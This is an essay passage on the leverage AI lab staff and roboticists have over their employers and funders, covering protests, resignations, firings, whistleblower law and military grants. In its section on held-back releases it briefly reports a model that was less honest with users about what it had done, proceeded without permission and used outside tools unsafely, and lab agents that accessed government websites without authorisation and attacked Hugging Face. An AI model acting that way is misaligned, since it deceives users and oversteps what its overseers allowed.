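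In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. A few days later Pichai published AI principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. He said Google would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. That October Google stopped competing for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit the principles.

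The staff had therefore won most of what they asked for within about two months. It helped that Google was short of machine-learning experts and competed fiercely for them, that newspapers were following the story, and that Maven was a small part of the company's business. Pichai could also grant the request without waiting for any other company to agree.

But the Pentagon found other contractors, including the data company Palantir, and Maven grew. "Someone else will do it" was therefore true of Google as well as of its engineers. The protest may have delayed the programme or raised its cost, but didn't stop it. Google itself later won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract in 2022, and in February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons and surveillance from its principles. Its executives justified the removal by saying that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and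 governments should work together on national security.

The promise lasted more than six years, a substantial result for one letter. But it was company policy, so the company could withdraw it without asking the people who had campaigned for it. Employees who want a lasting change would need to get it into a contract or a law, or stay organised enough to object again.

### The July 2026 letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that a slowdown would be possible if people later needed one (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They did not refuse to do anything. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) less accurately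 presented the letter as a demand to slow AI down.

*Pacing the Frontier* explains that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. This resembles Regan's puzzle, with labs in place of engineers. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that the others know it too. Schulman also wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

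The letter is weak evidence of staff power because so many of the bosses supported it. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. In 2018, Google's staff asked their employer to give something up. The 2026 letter was a joint request by employees and their employers for a government's help, and nobody threatened to stop work if the help didn't come.

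The letter's results so far are mostly political. Amodei called for slower progress that September, but had already signed the letter in July and so may have been moving in that direction anyway. The labs kept speeding up through the autumn. A better test of the signatories' resolve would be whether they would support their own company if it slowed down first and lost money.

### When AI does more of the work

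AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of their research. *Pacing the Frontier* states that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research altogether. A lab that can buy more computing power instead of hiring an engineer has very elastic demand for engineers. With e_D = 8 and e_S = 2, each withdrawal removes 0.8 of a job. That figure overstates the effect of refusing, because AI systems do what the engineer would have done and the lab loses hardly any work.

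If people do 40 per cent of a lab's research, divided evenly among them, and a tenth of them go on strike, the lab loses 4 per cent of its output. When people do only 10 per cent, the same strike reduces output by 1 per cent. On this simple view, the staff's power to slow a lab by leaving is shrinking every month, and those who plan to use it later may wait too long.

Some staff may still have a lot of influence, though, because people choose research directions, check results, approve large training runs and control access to the most powerful models. If the lab can't proceed without them, these few people could have more power than thousands of programmers had before. The engineer should therefore ask whether offer A is one of these jobs. Refusing to write code that a model could soon write will have little effect, but a person whose approval the lab needs could stop a dangerous project.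 That power lasts only as long as the lab keeps requiring human approval, so staff who have it should press now for rules that protect it.

Automation also affects adverse selection, because a lab that needs only 50 researchers can choose people who agree with its plans and has less reason to put up with those who don't. The publicity from a refusal depends less on how many researchers the lab needs. Reporters would probably still listen to a well-informed researcher who refused, even if the lab could do without that researcher's work.

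### What data would settle the question

The labs already have much of the evidence. Their hiring records could show how long a post stays empty after the first choice declines, how often nobody fills it, and how well the second choice performs. One person's refusal has little direct effect if most posts are filled within a month by people who do nearly as well, but a large one if a third of the posts stay empty for a year. The labs could let outside economists study these records without publishing anyone's name.

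To estimate the elasticities, economists need something that changes the supply of researchers without changing how many the labs want. A sudden change in visa rules might work if it kept some researchers out of one country but didn't affect demand for AI. Economists could then measure how much pay rose, how many jobs disappeared, and whether labs bought more computing power instead. They would also have to track the researchers who were kept out, since someone who joins a rival lab abroad hasn't left the field.

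A refusal matters if it changes how quickly or safely the labs develop AI, so jobs are only part of the question. Researchers could check whether teams that unexpectedly lost a member finished their projects later than similar teams that lost no one. They could repeat the comparison every few months to see whether the delay gets shorter as AI does more of the work. To test for adverse selection, they would need to know whether teams with more members who worry about AI report more faults or delay more releases. If those teams behave just like the others, safety suffers little when careful people stay away.

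## Can employees change what a lab does?

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two main ways people can respond when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave ("exit") or stay and argue for change ("voice"). Managers listen more to a critic who could easily go elsewhere, so the option of exit can strengthen voice. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most go first, and the organisation loses its best critics.

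The safety researcher with offer B needs to know how well employees can influence a frontier lab from inside, because the chance to do so was one of the main reasons to accept. The researcher also needs to know whether resigning would achieve anything if that fails.

### Releases that labs held back

The best recent example of voice comes from OpenAI, which planned to launch a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. In late September, the company scrapped the release over concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks alone, but it was less consistently honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

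However, these researchers were doing what OpenAI employs them to do, and nobody has reported that executives wanted to release the model anyway. The company also had other reasons to be careful. The week before, it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were about to meet President Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The decision also didn't hold OpenAI back for long, since the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November.

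OpenAI had also slowed down the original Astra that summer. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September it had decided that Astra did reach that level, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines as being able, with the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model, but limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

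That delay lasted about four weeks and followed from a threshold that OpenAI had written into its safety rules in advance. The staff who tested Astra only had to show that the model might have crossed that threshold, without having to persuade anyone that hacking was dangerous. But on 28 August, before the delay was over, OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model, as Nolan reported. The tests changed when one product came out and who could use all of it, but they didn't slow the work on its successor.

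Staff seem to have played a part in a smaller decision too. In March 2026 OpenAI shelved a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT after staff and investors objected, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) in The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed. The system for checking users' ages made too many mistakes, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of intimate chats, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026).

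In all three cases, the company had business reasons to agree with the people who were worried. A deceptive model annoys customers, a model that can hack anything invites regulation, and investors disliked the erotic chatbot. Stronger evidence of employees' influence would be a release that executives badly wanted and staff stopped, but there is no such case on the public record. That may be partly because labs don't publicize the arguments their executives lose. Still, a new recruit can expect speaking up to work best when it reminds managers of a rule they have already accepted or a consequence they would rather avoid.

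### The October dismissals

Three days after OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had fired three safety researchers. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups in which they denied mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies" on such information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

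The researchers give a different explanation. Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep it possible to monitor AI systems, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in Chan 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

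An outsider can't tell who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers shared or which policy they allegedly broke. A company whose models can break into well-protected systems has good reasons to guard its secrets. But both sides seem to accept that contact with outsiders was part of the work, so it's important to know what the researchers were allowed to share.

The firings' effect on colleagues may matter more than whether they were justified. The letter says that messages about the firings have made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" in ways that were normal until the week before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Even if OpenAI acted properly, staff who don't know which email to an evaluator could get them fired will send fewer emails. The researcher with offer B should ask any lab for a written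 rule on what staff may share with evaluators, and for the name of the person who approves what they share.

A similar dispute arose in 2024. After a major security incident at OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to protect its models from foreign spies. *OpenAI #8*, on the blog thezvi, quotes him saying that HR gave him an official warning for the memo. OpenAI later fired him. He says the stated reason was that he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with outside researchers, and OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised with the board did not lead to his dismissal. Two disputes in two years over sharing documents with outsiders suggest that such sharing is the riskiest part of a safety researcher's job at OpenAI, though they don't prove that the company punishes criticism.

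David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit around this time and called the company's culture "broken", as Digital Market Reports wrote in October. He left even though his job gave him one of the best positions in the company for putting concerns in writing. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

### What people achieved by leaving

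Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they trusted no one else to get there first. He asked other researchers whether they should keep working quietly because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

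In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not himself seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He had been there for only four months, so his warning is mainly a forecast by someone who had watched two labs compete.

Coxon's post collected more than 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint, his post drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, argues that timing made much of the difference, because Americans had turned against data centres since February. He also cites the availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible simply because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true or false warnings, so the size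 of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right.

It is also hard to show that Coxon changed any law or policy. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that month, but he had already been working on legislation, and the bill has not become law. OpenAI paused training two weeks after the resignation, but it attributed the pause to its own agents' behaviour, and its leaders had been warning about the pace of AI in the days before Coxon left. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon hadn't told readers what to do. However, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), he suggested that preventing a catastrophe might require a temporary ban on making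 models more capable.

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August and wrote about it only after Coxon's post. He thinks that even holding progress at today's pace, instead of the much faster pace the labs want, could be a win. He says this would take political will and legal protection, both of which are missing. Without that protection, companies that agreed to restrain themselves together could face antitrust claims. He doubts that the political will can appear while nobody outside the labs can see what is happening, so he wants companies to report their progress towards AI that improves itself, along with serious incidents and near misses.

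That is why he chose METR. An evaluator can publish its findings without asking permission to criticise its own employer, and METR's report on the Hugging Face attack gave the public far more detail than a resignation post could. But METR depends on labs for access and on staff to answer its questions, so an exit like Benton's still requires people inside the labs to speak up. If the October dismissals make lab staff reluctant to talk, people who leave for METR will learn less.

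The clearest example of an exit changing a lab's practice dates from 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign its agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported on these agreements that May, OpenAI dropped the clauses and released most former employees from them. According to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, Anthropic removed similar terms and said it wouldn't enforce old ones against people who raise safety concerns. The pressure worked because the demand was specific and easy to meet, and the practice was embarrassing to defend. Coxon's demand is much harder to grant, because a lab that stops alone falls behind its competitors.

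Exits can also weaken the people who remain, as Hirschman predicted. Fortune (2024) reported that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who worked on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research about the dangers of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

### The view of those who stay

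Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the effort to make AI systems want what people want them to. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one, though he rated the risk from current models as low. His colleague Samuel Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

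The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* calls this a trap because nobody thinks they can stop alone. On that reading, Coxon and Hubinger mostly agree that they are in a trap but disagree about what to do.

Hubinger's reply also made Coxon's warning much harder to dismiss. A departing engineer can look disgruntled, but Hubinger was in charge of solving the problem and confirmed the main claim while still employed. Admitting that your own team has no plan also does little to promote a product, so the reply doesn't fit well with some critics' view that warnings like these are a way to hype the product and invite regulation that would suit the biggest companies.

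Hirschman also saw a danger in staying. He wrote about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. The more harm an organisation can do, the more its members feel they must stay to prevent the worst, so a worsening policy can give them more reason to remain. This makes it easy to mistake ordinary careerism for public service. A safety researcher at a frontier lab could use the same reasoning to justify staying until a catastrophe happened.

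People also disagree about whether Anthropic's staff should have resisted its work on capabilities. The company was cautious at first. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says that Anthropic didn't want to speed up progress in capabilities, and that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 but kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. Since then, the company has repeatedly released some of the strongest models in the world.

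In an online exchange about this, one AI safety researcher argued that it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier forward, and that the world would be worse if its staff had objected more. The researcher thought that people in AI safety often have strong but rather arbitrary views about what a company must never do, so leaders are sometimes right to ignore them. The other participant replied that people who give their working lives to a company have a duty to find out whether it is doing serious harm, and should speak up if, for example, its leaders lobby against regulation.

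The first researcher conceded that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or very bad at predicting their own behaviour. That concession weakens the case for keeping quiet. Even if releasing stronger models turned out well, staff who had joined because of the company's early restraint had good reason to demand an explanation when that restraint ended. The company might next abandon a commitment that everybody agrees was important.

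### What bends judgement inside a lab

Money is the most obvious influence, and the value of employees' shares now changes daily. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, in what the Associated Press called the biggest flotation ever. The price fell below $83 within a week, but by 4 December it was about 45 per cent above it, according to Fortune. An employee with 20,000 shares would have gained almost $750,000 on paper in about two weeks (0.45 × 83 × 20,000). A gain like that would very probably affect how the employee judged the company's safety record.

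Employees lose unvested shares if they resign, which gives them a reason to stay until the shares vest. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That makes him more believable on Anthropic, though he still owns shares in OpenAI. People keep vested shares when they leave, but then have a reason to keep quiet until they sell.

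When a lab goes public, its employees can also become more financially independent. Before then, they may own shares worth millions on paper but still need a salary to pay a mortgage. Once they can sell, they can afford to quit or risk being fired. They can also sell or give away any shares that would bias them, if the company's trading rules allow it. An employee who can do this but keeps every share is choosing to keep the conflict of interest.

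Colleagues may influence people more than money does. Los Alamos gathered many young scientists in one remote place, under leaders they admired, and told them they were racing an enemy. People at a frontier lab can go home at night, but their situation is otherwise similar. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead. An engineer whose colleagues all believe a rival would be worse can go for months without hearing a good argument against that belief.

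Secrecy makes this harder to correct. An engineer who wonders whether a new model is too dangerous to train can't describe it to a friend outside the company and ask what they think. The only people who know enough to answer are colleagues who hold the same kind of shares.

Commitments can also weaken gradually. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. According to 10News, he wrote that it had become difficult to make sure the organisation's principles were truly guiding its actions. Around the time Coxon left, Anthropic announced steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict (Huamani, 2026). A promise like that is hard to enforce, because managers can nearly always decide that there is no conflict. Each small exception looks reasonable because employees compare it with the last one, not with what the company promised when they joined.

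### Deciding in advance when to leave

One remedy is to write down, before starting, what would make you leave. Some people in AI safety use a one-page template for any months-long project they have doubts about. They explain why they are doing the work, specifically enough that people they respect might disagree. Then they list red lines, which would definitely make them leave, and red flags, which would make them seriously consider leaving. They give a copy to someone they trust.

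The safety researcher with offer B might write that they will leave if any of these happens:

- The lab releases a model after their team has reported in writing that it fails one of the lab's own safety tests.
- The lab stops letting outside evaluators examine its most powerful models.
- A manager asks them to sign a public claim about safety that they think is false.
- After 18 months, they can't name a decision that their work has changed.

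A good condition describes something a friend could check. "If the company stops taking safety seriously" is useless because the person applying it will by then have spent two years learning to see things as the company does. A condition can also be so extreme that nothing triggers it until it is too late to matter.

Nobody seems to have studied whether this works for people at AI labs. The closest evidence comes from business experiments. Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw reported in 1992 that people playing managers put less extra money into a failing product if they had first set a minimum target for it. In 2006, Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of "if this happens, I will do that" plans and found that they had a fairly large effect on whether people reached their goals. Most of those goals were things people already wanted to do, such as exercising or taking pills. Giving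 up a salary and a circle of friends is much harder, so the effect on lab staff is probably smaller.

OpenAI's handling of the original Astra is also a little encouraging, because a threshold the company had set in advance delayed a valuable product. But the company wrote that rule and could have rewritten it. An employee can rewrite a private list in the same way, which is why a friend has a copy and can notice any changes.

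Breaking the rule will sometimes be right. Suppose someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 had promised to leave if the head of alignment admitted there was no plan for superintelligence. That condition was met in September 2026. They might reasonably decide that an honest admission was a good sign and stay to help. But because of the list, they would have had to explain that decision to a friend, when they might otherwise have read Hubinger's post and gone back to work.

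### What whistleblower law covers

In 2024 a group of current and former staff at frontier labs published a letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers of AI involve nothing illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of that gap. A frontier lab may not punish a protected employee for reporting what they have reasonable grounds to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The largest labs must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously and update them monthly on any report they make.

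The protection is narrow, however. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes the safety researcher but not the engineer with offer A, who would have to rely on older laws about reporting illegal conduct. Covered employees can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, the public, or outside evaluators such as METR. So a researcher who sent the same evidence to METR and to the attorney general might have this protection only for the message to the attorney general.

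The law also requires little of the labs, which limits what violations staff can report. In February 2026 a watchdog called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, which OpenAI denied. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it. A lab can face millions of dollars in penalties for breaking its plan, but it may face none if it first weakens the plan and announces the change.

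Anthropic's employees gained one federal protection when the company went public. American law forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic had to describe its risks to investors before it sold shares, so an employee who believes it lied to investors about how dangerous its models are can now report that as fraud. But if the prospectus admits that AI could cause a catastrophe, this law doesn't protect an employee who reports the same danger, because that isn't reporting fraud.

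Even a strong case can take years, and a court can't make other labs hire someone known for going to the authorities. An engineer on a work visa may have only weeks to find another sponsor after losing a job. Anyone who thinks they may need these laws should see an independent lawyer before sharing a document, because protection depends on whom they tell first and what they can show they believed at the time.

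## Military grants and robotics firms

Lab staff can argue against a release or resign. The roboticist with offer D loses both options once the navigation method is published, because any army can then use the paper to build the robot without asking. The roboticist does have more freedom at the start than most employees ever get, though the funder chooses which proposals to pay for and then uses the results as it likes. So nearly all of the roboticist's influence comes before they sign, when they decide what to work on and whose money to take.

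### Kuipers and the cruise missiles

Benjamin Kuipers faced both decisions while working on a problem very close to the one in offer D. For his 1977 doctoral thesis at MIT, he built a computer model of people's mental maps of a city. A printed map puts everything in one frame, but Kuipers's model stored routes, places joined by paths, and small local maps that didn't have to line up with one another.

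Benjamin Kuipers had already done two years of alternative service as a conscientious objector. After his thesis, he spent a year on a grant from DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research, and found that his maps mainly interested military agencies that wanted cruise missiles that could navigate themselves. He didn't want his life's work to contribute to war, according to the University of Michigan's *Benjamin Kuipers*, a biographical page that ends with his initials. He has refused military money ever since.

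At first this meant giving up his research on maps. He told The Village Voice, for its article *Make Robots Not War*, that the only agency willing to support the research wanted to build smart cruise missiles, so he switched to AI in medicine. He studied how kidney specialists reason, then wrote an algorithm that works out how a system could behave when you know only roughly how its parts affect one another. He returned to maps in the late 1980s, this time for robots. The switch to medicine did his career no lasting harm, since two of his papers from that period were among the 25 most cited in the first fifty volumes of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

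Kuipers's refusal of military funding didn't keep his ideas away from armies, since he published them. He values the refusal as what he calls a testimony, a public demonstration that a computer scientist can succeed without that funding. He also turns down military grants he thinks are harmless because, in words that Trinity News quotes, "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". If he took one grant for a good cause, a student watching him would have to guess where he drew the line.

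Kuipers's example shows that refusing military funding can work, but not that it usually does. Steven Aftergood, a policy analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Village Voice that in many fields only the Defense Department will pay. A young roboticist without Kuipers's talent might refuse and never get a laboratory.

Kuipers has also watched what happens to people who accept. A colleague starts on a project that is completely fine. When the grant comes up for renewal, students depend on it, and the programme officer offers to fund the same work if the proposal uses a military example. At the next renewal, money for pure research is short, but there is some for applications. Later the colleague visits commanders to persuade them that the invention will help in the field. After a decade or two, the colleague thinks their younger self was naive.

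He gives no names or numbers, so it's unclear how common this is. John Horgan describes his own small first step in Scientific American's *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?* He calls himself a peacenik, but he was flattered when a contractor offered to pay for his ideas, and he told himself there was no harm as long as he proposed nothing that violated his principles. The roboticist could guard against gradual compromise by writing down which renewal terms they would refuse, and by keeping enough civilian funding to pay their students if they turn down a grant.

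### Nourbakhsh and the rescue robot

Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, also refuses military money. The university gets 42 per cent of its research funding from the Defense Department. His best-known argument is about a DARPA contest that looked entirely humane. After the Fukushima nuclear disaster in 2011, DARPA challenged roboticists to build a machine that could open doors, turn valves and drive an ordinary car. Brian Gerkey of the Open Source Robotics Foundation said there was good evidence that a robot doing such simple tasks could have averted much of the disaster.

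Nourbakhsh accepts that such a robot could do good. But in KCUR's *When Robots Can Kill, It's Unclear Who Will Be To Blame* (2014), he says that if it can drive a car, climb a ladder and work a jackhammer, it can also handle an AK-47 and the controls of military machines. Both uses rely on the same abilities, so the roboticist can't build a robot capable of only the good ones. Peter Singer, a specialist on robots in war, makes the point with the example of a researcher who was building a baseball-playing robot for the Navy and insisted it had nothing to do with war. Singer asked how catching a fly ball might resemble intercepting a missile.

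Emily Hamner, who worked in Nourbakhsh's lab, was less strict. She said she would weigh each project's benefits against its harms, but wouldn't train a shooting robot to recognise people. Her approach is close to the success test and would let her accept work on artificial blood but turn down work on a guidance system. Kuipers would say that judging projects case by case doesn't send anyone a clear message.

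### Reasons to accept

The most direct objection to Kuipers is that defence is legitimate. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) argues that any group of people has to secure its own continuation, partly by making sure nobody thinks attacking it is worthwhile. If she is right, some competent engineers have to help. A reader commenting on *The Lie of “It’s Just Math”* (2020) pointed out that plenty of mathematicians think this way about their own field, and added that the National Security Agency claims to be America's largest employer of mathematicians.

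Kuipers replies as a pacifist. His essay on refusing military money argues that military action harms civilians and so creates new threats, and that only non-violent methods can protect a country in the long run. This will convince few people who believe in armies. *Why I do not accept funding from the armed forces* gives a different reason that might persuade them. It isn't pacifist and allows that America may need a military, but it rejects the military's money because of how the military has behaved, above all the children it has killed with drones. That reason would weaken if the military behaved better.

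A second objection is that much of the work is harmless or even beneficial. Captain John Hobday of the Office of Naval Research asked The Village Voice how artificial blood could be anything but defensive, and said that a detector for chemical weapons would save lives in the New York subway. As a student, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Douglas Osheroff helped observe the centre of the Milky Way in infrared. The Air Force funded the work because it wanted to know the background against which it would have to spot incoming missiles, and Osheroff sees nothing wrong with that.

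Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who opposed the "Star Wars" missile shield, advised friends to take its money and do useful physics so that it wouldn't go to waste. Steve Potter, a neuroscientist who refuses military funds, answers this with a saying he keeps on his noticeboard. In it, the philosopher John Passmore says that scientists who take the Navy's money are cheating if they know the work will be useless to the Navy, and must take responsibility if they know it will be useful. This is an objection to what Zimmerman advised, but not to Osheroff, who knew what the Air Force wanted and was glad to help.

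Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, accepted Army money for research directly on the use of lethal force by robots. He designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each attack a robot proposes. It blocks any attack that the laws of war or the robot's orders prohibit, and any attack that the orders don't require. If an attack passes, the software looks for the weapon and aim that would do the least damage to bystanders.

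Arkin thinks such robots could eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or anger and doesn't need to shoot first to save itself. He cites an Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, in which about a tenth admitted mistreating civilians. He doesn't think the robots are ready, and has supported a moratorium on them until they can do better than people.

Arkin's version of success would be a good one, and Kuipers's refusal does nothing to bring it about. But Arkin tested the governor in simulations that already identified people and objects for the software, so the tests skipped the hardest part, which is telling a farmer from a fighter. The governor is also a separate piece of software, so an army could buy a robot that finds and tracks people without the part that makes it hold fire.

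### What the Pentagon asked researchers for

Many researchers who take military money say that they do basic research, too far from any weapon to matter. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, tested this claim by reading the Defense Department's calls for proposals. They started with 46,175 calls from a government website, narrowed these to the 9,292 that came from the department, and kept only the PDFs, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They made the collection searchable, grouped calls that the department reissued from year to year, used a statistical model to sort passages by topic, and then chose documents to read closely.

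They found that officials often put a military purpose into calls for basic research. A 2024 fellowship for "blue sky" research, which has no application in mind, also required the work to serve long-term national security needs. The Army Research Office suggested that laser sensing could help aim artillery. In 2016, one programme called for links between brains and machines to help people recover from brain injuries, but its later calls were for links that would connect soldiers with AI systems. Researchers who stayed with such a programme might have gone through the renewals Kuipers described without being singled out.

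Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem". Officials praise a technique, then explain that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions and offer money to fix that. In 2018 officials complained of deep learning's "crippling fragility", and some grant calls ruled it out. By about 2021 they were treating it as inevitable, although they still listed serious flaws. Researchers who fix those flaws may think they are only making a method more reliable, but its unreliability may be what keeps it off the battlefield.

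These findings show what officials wanted, but not what researchers did with the money or whether any weapon resulted. Widder and colleagues call their analysis indicative, and they chose the examples themselves, so the analysis can't show what share of grant calls mention combat. They openly criticize military funding, though Gururaja acknowledges that such funding partly supports his own work. Still, a researcher can hardly claim that a purpose is remote when it is written in the grant call.

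The label does make some difference. Basic and applied research together make up less than 10 per cent of the department's research and development budget. Basic research gets about a third as much as applied, so it accounts for less than 2.5 per cent. Policy has also varied. In the 1960s DARPA's computing office often assumed that whatever was good for the nation would be good for the agency, according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*. But even DARPA's most basic funding decisions have involved some discussion of how the armed forces could use the work.

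### Search without rescue

In *Towards Closing the Gap Between Moral Justifications for Research and Actual Impacts*, Jackson and Scott (2026) coined "sidepromising" for developing a harmful technology while emphasizing its hypothetical benefits and playing down its harms. Their main example is "search and rescue," a phrase they found in 155 papers from a leading robotics conference over 20 years, and in about 192 from a smaller conference on how people and robots interact.

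Jackson and Scott then looked at what some of this research could do. A few machines do rescue people, such as a Japanese robot that draws an injured person inside its body on a conveyor belt, but far more projects only search for them. One public collection of training images for rescue drones includes people running and people who seem to be hiding under cars. Jackson and Scott concede that a flood might leave someone under a car, but note that a person who fears a drone would hide there too. They estimate that drones have helped rescue about as many people in total, by one manufacturer's count, as drone strikes killed in Pakistan in 2010 alone.

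Other projects seem useless for rescue. One robot supposedly meant for it is 4 centimetres tall and is fired from a grenade launcher, though its designers also mentioned reconnaissance. Jackson and Scott see the same habit in machine learning, where researchers promise to transform medicine with tools that may only make hospitals more profitable.

They blame incentives more than dishonesty. Researchers need the approval of colleagues, who like humane purposes, and of funders, who may want something else. They suggest, among other remedies, that a journal could require authors who promise a rescue robot to cite evidence of a rescue within eight years, and strike out the promise if they can't. Authors could also file yearly requests for government records on how agencies have used their work.

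Jackson and Scott call this work in progress, and the counts are its weakest part. The larger conference publishes roughly a thousand papers a year, so 155 papers over two decades is about 1 per cent. They didn't check who had paid for each paper, so the counts don't measure how often papers with humane introductions had military funding. Their examples do show that such introductions are easy to write, which is reason enough for the roboticist to distrust their own.

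The success test is therefore more reliable for offer D if the roboticist imagines success as the funder describes it. They can compare their proposal with the funder's call and ask what each part of the money would buy. If all of it pays for moving through an unfamiliar building and finding people, the project is about search. Getting an injured person out takes other inventions, and if nobody is paying for those, the roboticist shouldn't mainly imagine collapsed buildings. They should just as readily imagine soldiers entering a house, police, and whoever copies the method next.

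### Safety research for the military

In early 2026 the company AE Studio invited alignment researchers to join AICRAFT, a small DARPA-funded programme. Six researchers would each get a team of engineers for two weeks to test a risky idea, plus $1,000 for about four hours of their own time. The most promising project might continue for three months. AE Studio hoped that success would persuade the government to invest much more in alignment.

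One critic, who is strongly anti-war, compared this to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. The critic thought armies the worst possible users of AI, and argued that making a system obey an army isn't enough, because the system should also have firm moral principles. A defender answered that the money was for basic research, and that the military would build AI whatever alignment researchers did. If they stayed away to avoid complicity, the military's systems would be less safe. The defender also called the demand for moral principles a wish rather than a technical proposal.

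The reply about basic research is weak. AE Studio said in its announcement that DARPA wanted military-grade AI, and gave the military's need for reliable systems as a reason to expect more money. The reply about moral principles is too quick, since Carlsmith went to work on Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which is an attempt to give a model something like them. The strongest point is that an army that fields unreliable AI may kill people by accident. Whether that justifies joining depends on what the army does with AI it can trust. A commander who doesn't trust a system might keep it out of combat, so making it reliable could increase attacks while reducing accidents.

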